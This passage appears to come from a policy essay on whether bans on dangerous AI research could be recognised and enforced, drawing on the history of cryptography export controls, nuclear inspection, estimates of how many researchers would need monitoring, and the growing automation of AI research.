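Cryptography is the study of codes that keep messages private. For decades after the Second World War, nearly all American experts in it worked for the government, mostly at the National Security Agency (NSA), which breaks foreign codes and protects American ones. In 1976 Whitfield Diffie and Martin Hellman of Stanford published a way for two strangers to communicate privately without first sharing a secret key. The next year three researchers at MIT devised RSA, a practical system based on the same idea.

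British intelligence had discovered both methods by 1974 and kept them secret until 1997. Britain's lead still lasted only a few years, because the American academics found the same ideas independently.

In July 1977 Joseph Meyer, a member of the IEEE, wrote to warn the society that one of its forthcoming conferences might break the law. American export rules classed encryption as a munition, so sending a paper on it abroad without a licence could be a crime. Meyer did not mention that he worked for the NSA, which later said that he had acted on his own. The letter led MIT to stop mailing copies of the RSA paper for several months. Stanford's lawyers advised Hellman to present two papers in place of his students, who could less easily survive a long court case. The students stood beside him while he spoke, and none of them faced prosecution.

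In 1978 government lawyers concluded that requiring a licence to publish privately developed cryptography violated the First Amendment. The NSA's director, Bobby Inman, still wanted some control, and in 1981 a study group of academics and officials proposed a voluntary system. Authors would send their papers to the NSA and to a journal at the same time. The agency could ask for changes, and a five-member advisory committee could consider disputes, but authors who disagreed could publish anyway. George Davida, a computer scientist who had once received a secrecy order for his encryption device, dissented because he thought even voluntary restraints would damage research.

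Many authors cooperated, and by most accounts the agency objected to few of their papers. In one case, in 1989, the agency asked Xerox not to publish new ciphers by Ralph Merkle, one of the students from 1977, and the company agreed. But John Gilmore, a programmer who opposed the restrictions, obtained a copy and posted it to an internet discussion group.

Formally, this system looked much like Breit's. But Breit was a fellow physicist whose colleagues shared his fear of Germany, whereas the NSA read other people's messages and so had an obvious interest in weak codes. Researchers therefore had good reason to ask whose security the agency was protecting.

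### Export controls, Bernstein and Junger

The government had more success controlling software, because companies selling products are easier to punish than professors giving talks. In the early 1990s American companies could readily export programs only if their keys were short, typically 40 bits. A 40-bit key has about 1.1 trillion possible values, so a computer testing a million a second would try them all in less than 13 days. The 128-bit keys that companies sold at home had about 3 × 10²⁶ times as many possible values. In 1995 a French student used spare computers to break a 40-bit key from Netscape's web browser in eight days.

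The rules also treated the same text differently depending on its form. In 1994 the State Department let the engineer Philip Karn export a book that contained encryption programs, but not a disk of the same programs. Volunteers later exported an entire encryption program, PGP, by printing it in books that others scanned abroad.

Daniel Bernstein, a graduate student at Berkeley, wanted to publish an encryption program called Snuffle and a paper explaining it. Officials told him he would need a licence as an arms exporter. He sued in 1995, and a federal judge held the following year that source code is speech. In May 1999 an appeals panel agreed, two to one, that the licensing rules were an unconstitutional prior restraint. The full court then withdrew that decision so that more judges could rehear the case, but the government relaxed its rules before the rehearing. A judge dismissed the case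 in 2003.

Peter Junger, a law professor in Ohio, wanted to put encryption programs on his course website. Officials said he could export the printed chapter of his textbook but needed a licence to post the code. In April 2000 an appeals court ruled that the First Amendment protects source code because programmers use it to exchange ideas. It sent the case back to a lower court without striking down the export rules. These cases helped establish that code can be speech, but neither produced a final ruling against the controls.

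Commercial pressure probably did more than the courts to loosen export controls on encryption. Banks and online shops needed strong encryption, and American software companies complained that they were losing foreign customers. In January 2000, three months before Junger won his appeal, the government allowed companies to export most commercial encryption after a single technical review.

By then the controls had little left to protect. A mathematician could invent a cipher with pen and paper and test it on an ordinary computer, so the government had no scarce material to control, as it had with plutonium. Foreign researchers did not need American permission, and a 1999 survey by George Washington University found 805 encryption products from 35 other countries. The following year the American government chose a Belgian design as its new standard cipher.

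The export controls delayed the spread of strong encryption in ordinary software, and American spies presumably read some messages they would otherwise have missed. The controls also did lasting harm. In 2015 researchers found that attackers could trick many websites and browsers into using the weak keys that programmers had added in the 1990s to comply with the controls.

### What each side in the AI dispute takes from these cases

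People who want to restrict AI research usually cite nuclear weapons as a precedent. Governments contained that technology for decades by tracking a scarce material, and Scher and colleagues propose doing much the same with AI chips. The uranium centrifuge also supports their case for a research ban, because it shows how a better method can weaken a control on materials.

AI differs from nuclear weapons in several ways that weaken the comparison. Anyone who steals the weights of a trained model can copy them in hours, which is impossible with plutonium. The American government owned nearly all of the country's fissile material from the beginning, whereas companies already hold millions of AI chips and use them for ordinary business. Physicists learned to make bombs more efficiently, but each bomb still needed kilograms of fissile material. Nobody knows of a similar minimum for the computation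 that AI needs.

The example of 1940 is also hard to repeat. The physicists who accepted Breit's censorship feared the same enemy and mostly wanted credit, which they could still get when their papers were published later with the original dates. AI companies want a lead over their rivals, and delayed credit would not make up for lost sales.

Defenders of free inquiry prefer the example of cryptography, where the government used letters, reviews and export rules but could not stop people from sharing mathematics. Much AI research is similar, because a researcher could describe a method in a few pages and a colleague abroad could try it on a small model the same week.

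But a government can control the chips that large models need, and ciphers needed nothing comparable. The developers of such models are also concentrated in the United States and China, so an agreement between those governments would bind far more of the field than American export rules did. Most importantly, the failure to contain encryption was survivable. Police and spies lost access to some messages, but almost everyone else gained privacy and safer payments. That failure is good evidence that such controls are hard to maintain, but we can infer little from it about what would happen if governments failed to contain a much more dangerous discovery.

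## Whether dangerous AI research can be recognised and policed

A ban on a line of AI research would need reviewers who can identify dangerous projects and inspectors who can find anyone who ignores it. Limits in biology tended to hold when anyone could describe the forbidden experiment in a sentence. Dangerous AI research can be harder to recognise, because a cheaper way to train models, for example, looks much like ordinary engineering.

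### Would a reviewer have stopped the transformer?

Suppose that in 2016 a reviewer had to refuse any project likely to make general AI much cheaper to train, and that the Google team behind the transformer had submitted its plan. Most language programs of the time were recurrent networks, which processed a sentence one word at a time because each step needed the result of the one before. The team wanted to rely entirely on attention, a calculation that compares every word in a sentence directly with every other, so that many processors could share the work. *Attention Is All You Need* (Vaswani, Shazeer and colleagues, 2017) tested the design mainly on translation from English into German and French.

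The reviewer would probably have let the project through. Translation is a specific application, and even Scher and colleagues, who drafted the agreement on superintelligence, would not restrict research on specific applications. The eventual reduction in computation did not look alarming either. On the French task, the larger transformer needed a little under a fifth of the computation used by the least demanding earlier single model in the comparison, a smaller reduction than the tenfold one our researcher has in mind. In 2016 nobody knew how large the reduction would be, and some specialists doubted the idea would work.

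A stricter reviewer could have objected to the team's aim of faster training, which was one of the design's main selling points. *Transformer*, Uszkoreit's (2017) announcement on Google's research blog, listed lower training computation among the design's advantages. But Vaswani and colleagues name three other designs of the period, the Extended Neural GPU, ByteNet and ConvS2S, that also tried to reduce step-by-step calculation. A rule strict enough to stop the transformer for its aim would also have stopped these three, none of which became the basis of today's language models.

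A pilot study might have misled the reviewer as well. In *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI*, Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues (2025) trained small transformers and recurrent networks to the same levels of performance. The recurrent networks needed 7.9 times as much computation as the transformers to reach an easy level, and 29 times as much to reach a harder one. The researchers estimate that the gap was about 77-fold for large models in 2017, so a small trial could have shown only about a tenth of the gain.

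Specialists still disagree about the size of the gain. Scher and colleagues credit the transformer with a 7.2-fold saving and Gundlach and colleagues with a 60-fold saving, though both cite the same 2024 study of algorithmic progress. The two figures may describe different comparisons, but a legal threshold would have to specify which one to use.

One famous miss would not prove that reviewers always fail. In a fair trial, reviewers would score several thousand new proposals, and the organisers would seal the scores and check five years later which projects had produced large savings. They would have to count false alarms as well as misses. If one proposal in a thousand leads to a very large saving, and reviewers catch 90 percent of those but wrongly flag 5 percent of the rest, then among 10,000 proposals they would catch nine of the ten that lead to such savings and wrongly flag about 500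 others. Someone who thinks the alternative is extinction might accept stopping all the flagged projects, but most of the scientists affected would have lost their projects to a false alarm.

There is some evidence that research is partly predictable. Artiles, Weiss and colleagues (2026), in *The Alien Space of Science*, built a program from papers on language models published before 2025 and used it to rank possible combinations of ideas. Its top choices, less than 1 percent of the total, included combinations from real 2025 papers about 36 times as often as chance would predict. For combinations classed as strictly novel, the best result was only about three times chance. Surprising ideas like the transformer would presumably be hard to predict. The program ranked combinations by whether their ideas fitted together, whereas a reviewer would need to know how much computation the ideas would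 save.

### Safety research that also makes models more useful

In 2017 researchers at OpenAI and DeepMind, several of whom worked on AI safety, published a way to train AI systems from human feedback. It works roughly like this:

1. People look at two things a system has done and choose the better one.
2. A second model learns from these choices to predict what people will prefer.
3. The system then trains to score well on those predictions.

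The researchers wanted a way to teach goals that are hard to write as a formula, such as being polite. In 2022 OpenAI reported that people preferred answers from a 1.3-billion-parameter model trained this way to those from the original 175-billion-parameter GPT-3. ChatGPT used the method later that year, and its success drew enormous investment into AI. Barnett (2025), in *Compute Requirements for Algorithmic Innovation in Frontier AI Models*, counts training from human feedback among the techniques behind "substantial algorithmic progress".

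A reviewer who approved the method as safety research would have helped set off a commercial race, but refusing it would have blocked one of the main ways developers teach models to decline harmful requests.

Human feedback plausibly made existing abilities easier to use, for the most part, and added few new ones. Researchers could test whether this is true of safety techniques in general by training matched models with and without each technique, then measuring how safely the models behave and how well they do at difficult tasks such as programming. A ban could exempt safety research without much risk if most techniques improved behaviour and left ability roughly unchanged, but if the two usually rose together, the exemption would let through much of what the ban was supposed to stop.

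Even people who fear superintelligence disagree about whether a broad research ban would hold back safety work. Some think safety researchers learn most from the strongest models they can still control, so a ban would slow the work that might eventually make it safe to lift. Others expect an international body to give extra computing power to any safety team that can show it needs it. They have to assume that the body would decide quickly and would not treat every request as a disguised attempt to build a more capable system.

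Dangerous research can also come from a project that has harmless aims and nothing to do with general AI. In 2022 Fabio Urbina and colleagues reported that a drug-discovery model they normally used to avoid toxic molecules could generate thousands of highly toxic ones. The agreement on superintelligence would not have restricted this project, because it expressly encourages drug-discovery research. A ban on such research would also stop the search for medicines, so a government worried about these tools would have to look at who can use them and for what.

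### A standing body for borderline cases

Scher and colleagues do not expect a treaty text to settle such questions. They would leave borderline cases to the Research Controls division described earlier, on which every member country would have a representative. They compare it to the American agency that decides day to day which nuclear information is secret. They also acknowledge that prohibiting broad categories of research "presents a challenge" when companies already have the know-how. The drafters have said publicly that they lack good answers on the details of Article VIII. Scher (2026), in *Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research*, leaves open which research should be off limits and considers only how governments could check compliance.

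It is reasonable to leave some details to a specialist body, as nuclear regulation does, but AI officials would often have to predict what a method will do in a model that nobody has trained. Nuclear officials have the easier task of deciding whether a document describes part of a bomb. Scher himself calls the later effects of research "inherently difficult" to predict. AI officials would also face constant pressure from companies, and from governments that wanted doubtful cases decided in favour of their own laboratories.

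Under part of the agreement, medium-sized training runs, between 10²² and 10²⁴ FLOP, could use only methods that inspectors had already approved, for example from a published list. Inspectors would then have to check whether a method was new, which is much easier than predicting whether it was dangerous. Under this rule, developers could not have used the transformer in a monitored training run without approval, however harmless it looked. The rule would also delay every useful new method until it was approved, and it would not stop researchers from developing new methods on small computers.

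Before anyone creates such a body, researchers could fairly easily test whether its decisions would be consistent by asking two separate panels, perhaps one American and one Chinese, to classify the same few hundred borderline proposals. When NeurIPS gave the same papers to two committees in 2021, the committees mostly flagged different papers for ethics review. If expert panels on restricted research agreed no more often, a scientist could not know in advance whether her project was legal.

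### How many people inspectors would have to watch

If the rules were clear, Scher and colleagues argue, inspectors could watch a good share of the people able to break them, because few people have the skills to advance the most capable models. They estimate that the leading AI companies have about 5,000 technical staff. They added up the contributors named in reports on six models, including GPT-5 and DeepSeek-V3, to get 2,708, then allowed for companies that publish no such lists. The head of an Amazon laboratory thought that fewer than 150 people could be trusted with a giant computing budget to develop a leading model.

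Their wider estimates are much larger. The table adds a rough calculation of the number of inspectors needed to interview everyone once a year, assuming each interview takes two inspectors two days and each inspector works 220 days a year.

| Group | Estimated size | Inspectors needed |
|---|---|---|
| Technical staff of leading AI companies | About 5,000 | About 90 |
| People who attend the top AI conferences | About 70,000 | About 1,300 |
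| Employees of the main AI hardware companies | About 1 million | About 18,000 |
| People with basic technical knowledge of AI | Millions or tens of millions | About 180,000 for every 10 million |

The International Atomic Energy Agency has a few hundred nuclear inspectors, so interviewing the staff of the leading AI companies looks feasible. Interviewing everyone at the conferences would be expensive but possible. With any larger group, inspectors would have to choose whom to question and could easily miss someone. If the researcher with the cheaper training method works at a small university, she is probably one of the 70,000, or perhaps one of the millions.

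Interviews may also fail to expose violations, because people who are breaking the law will usually lie about it, and Scher notes that scientists have not established that polygraphs are reliable for screening. He thinks even a weak signal could prompt a closer look. It could, but if very few researchers are cheating, most of those who fail such a test will be innocent.

Auditors could do better inside known organisations. The United States has stationed full-time inspectors at every nuclear power plant since 1978, and a few dozen AI companies would need no more inspectors. But an auditor in an AI company would have a harder job, because two engineers can share a promising idea in conversation. Scher has more confidence in AI programs that read all of a company's code and alert inspectors only when they find a forbidden method, which would also protect trade secrets. Inspectors would still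 have to make sure that the company gave the program all its code and that nobody had found a way to fool it.

For secret projects, he expects whistleblowers and intelligence agencies to be most effective. His model for rewards is an American programme that gives people who report financial crimes 10 to 30 percent of the money collected, and has paid out more than 2 billion dollars since 2010. Whistleblowing works best against large teams. If each member independently has a 2 percent chance of reporting the project in a given year, a team of 100 has an 87 percent chance of being exposed that year, compared with about 10 percent for a team of five.

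Governments could measure these chances by paying volunteers to run, say, 20 mock secret projects of different sizes, with harmless work in place of the forbidden kind. They could then count how many projects the inspectors found without help. Some of the people called for interview could be secret participants, to test how often interviewers can identify them. If inspectors found none of 20 small projects, the true chance of finding one would probably be below 14 percent.

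### What large computers reveal and small ones hide

A project that needs thousands of AI chips is hard to hide, and many AI ideas eventually need testing at that scale. Engineers report that methods which work well in small experiments often work less well than expected in large models, so a secret team would want to test its result on a large cluster before trusting it.

The findings of Gundlach and colleagues therefore help inspectors, even though they make a reviewer's job harder. If the full gain from an important method appears only at large scale, a small trial won't reveal it to either the reviewer or a team breaking the rules. Scher would use this by having inspectors check the code of every large training run for methods nobody has seen before. A team that made a discovery in secret could not then use it on a monitored cluster without revealing it to the inspectors.

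The early stages are much less visible. Barnett listed 36 innovations used in the openly available Llama and DeepSeek families of language models, and estimated how much computing power each took to develop. About half could still have been developed if nobody could use more than eight H100 chips at once, which is half the number the agreement would let anyone keep unmonitored. A quarter of the innovations needed almost no computation.

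Training all the models for the transformer paper took about 4 × 10¹⁹ FLOP. A single H100 chip running at half speed could do that in about a day. So even if a 2016 reviewer had refused the project, anyone with one modern chip could now repeat the experiments in private.

Barnett's figures probably understate the computation that researchers used, because they leave out failed experiments and later tests on larger models. Among innovations that needed significant computation, the reported amount grew about 2.5-fold a year. If that continued, the typical one would need about 10²⁴ FLOP by 2028, which would be much easier for inspectors to detect. But a cap would give researchers a strong reason to use less computation, so the past trend may not continue.

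Theoretical research leaves almost no trace, because a mathematician can find a better learning rule on paper without using chips or electricity that regulators could monitor. Scher and colleagues accept that a few people working on an alternative to current methods with ordinary computers might escape notice. The cryptography controls failed partly because such work is hard to detect, but most ideas for training large models still have to be tested on a large model, which takes chips and electricity.

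An experiment could test how much AI research can be done in secret. Several skilled teams would each get 16 chips for a year to try to make training cheaper, and independent engineers would then test the best results in large models. If nearly all the gains disappeared in the large models, controlling large clusters would be enough for now. If many remained, governments would have to monitor people as well as chips, or accept that the methods would keep improving.

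### When AI systems do the research

A code of ethics binds people, but an AI system has no professional membership to lose. *The Past and Future of AI Scientists* (King, 2026), a survey of machines that do science, lists moral responsibility among the things people are still better at.

A code can hold people responsible for the instructions they give AI systems as long as the systems only carry them out, but this gets harder as the systems take on more of the work. In September 2026 Anthropic reported that its model Claude led 26 percent of the company's AI research and development in August, under human supervision, up from less than 1 percent in February. Anthropic used its own models to make those ratings, which is a reason for caution about the exact numbers. The same month, OpenAI said it had a system that could do well-defined research tasks of a few days, but that people still set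 its research priorities.

A code can ask a researcher to consider whether to pursue a question, but this does not work if no person chose the question. Suppose a company tells a thousand copies of a model to reduce training costs by any legal means, and one of them finds a tenfold saving overnight. No scientist chose that line of inquiry or had a chance to reconsider it. A code could require the person who started the work to set limits, keep records and read the results before anyone used them. That person might be able to do this for ten experiments a day, but not for ten thousand.

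Scher thinks automating AI research would make a ban harder to enforce in some ways and easier in others. AI systems are easy to copy and harder to find than human experts, but monitoring them raises fewer moral and legal objections. A government could have every request to a model scanned for forbidden research, whereas few people would tolerate the same scanning of scientists' conversations. However, users might disguise their requests. Running a model also takes far fewer chips than training one, so inspectors would have to cover nearly all the chips in the world to be confident of detecting forbidden research.

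Scher considers secret data centres the hardest problem. A secret project now needs both experts and chips, and the experts could reveal it. Once models can do the research without help, the project will need only chips and a copy of a capable model, so interviews, employment checks and rewards for whistleblowers would lose much of their value. He therefore wants governments to prevent the development and spread of models that can automate AI research, for example by limiting how much code they are trained on. Such a limit would also make the models worse at programming, one of their most popular uses.

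The timing of a ban may then matter as much as its wording. A useful trial would give AI systems a small cluster and no expert help, then check whether any efficiency gains they found held up in larger models. If the systems failed, it would still be worth monitoring human experts, but if they succeeded, the estimate of 5,000 people to monitor would be out of date. Outside assessors could also use the same records to repeat the companies' ratings of how much work their models lead.

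### Would a ban move the work elsewhere?

Critics of research bans expect the work to continue abroad or in secret, where the people doing it may be less careful. Marchant and Pope warned that researchers could respond to a ban by moving to another country. If the United States alone banned work on cheaper training, for example, a researcher could take a job abroad.

Research banned in one country could continue elsewhere even if no researchers emigrated, because capable teams already exist in several countries. *Rethinking LLM Advancement* (2025) notes that the Chinese company DeepSeek reported using about 2.8 million chip-hours to train its V3 model, compared with about 31 million for a Llama model of similar or lower performance, even though DeepSeek's chips were inferior. Some people doubt DeepSeek's figures, but if the figures are even roughly right, an American ban would leave a strong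 foreign group free to keep looking for ways to train models with less computing power.

Supporters of an international agreement can accept all this, since they want the ban to apply everywhere. They also argue that most researchers obey the law. Scher and colleagues think most want to be "law-abiding, gainfully employed citizens" and would change subject if a ban meant losing their funding and their colleagues' respect. Scher guesses that effort on the most capable AI would fall to between 1 and 10 percent of its earlier level, though he calls the figure speculative. Investors would also leave, which might matter more than the researchers' own views.

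How much that would slow progress depends on how the speed of progress changes with research effort. At the threefold yearly improvement assumed earlier, a training run at the agreement's limit would match the computation behind GPT-4 after 2.8 years. If the speed of progress is proportional to effort, cutting effort to a tenth would increase the wait to about 28 years. But ten times as many researchers rarely make discoveries ten times as fast, because they often duplicate one another's work. If speed instead follows the square root of effort, the same cut would increase the wait to about nine years.

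Both calculations may underestimate how much a ban would slow research, because people working in secret cannot easily build on each other's results. They may also greatly overestimate it, because the few who continued might be unusually able or well funded, and AI systems could replace many of the researchers who left. Slowing the field is also enough only if people use the extra time. Nine years might be plenty to prepare for better cyberattacks, but Scher and colleagues think making superintelligence safe could take decades.

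People's ordinary obedience to the law is less likely to prevent covert government projects, because a scientist in one would be following her own government's orders and might believe that a rival country was cheating too. The Soviet germ-weapons programme continued for years under a treaty that forbade it. Inspections would help more than penalties for individuals. The agreement allows them at short notice, but only if every member of its governing council agrees. Since the United States and China would both sit on that council, either could block an inspection of its own sites.

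Existing restrictions could provide better evidence on whether research moves abroad. Researchers could follow the scientists whose virus experiments lost American funding in 2025, along with similar scientists whose work was unaffected, and record who changed subject, found private money or moved to another country. If a country restricts AI research, the same method could track job changes, publications and computer rentals. The critics would be supported if the restricted research fell in that country but rose by as much elsewhere, and the case for the ban would be stronger if the worldwide total fell. Hidden projects would not appear in these records, so governments would still need the mock projects to estimate how many they were missing.
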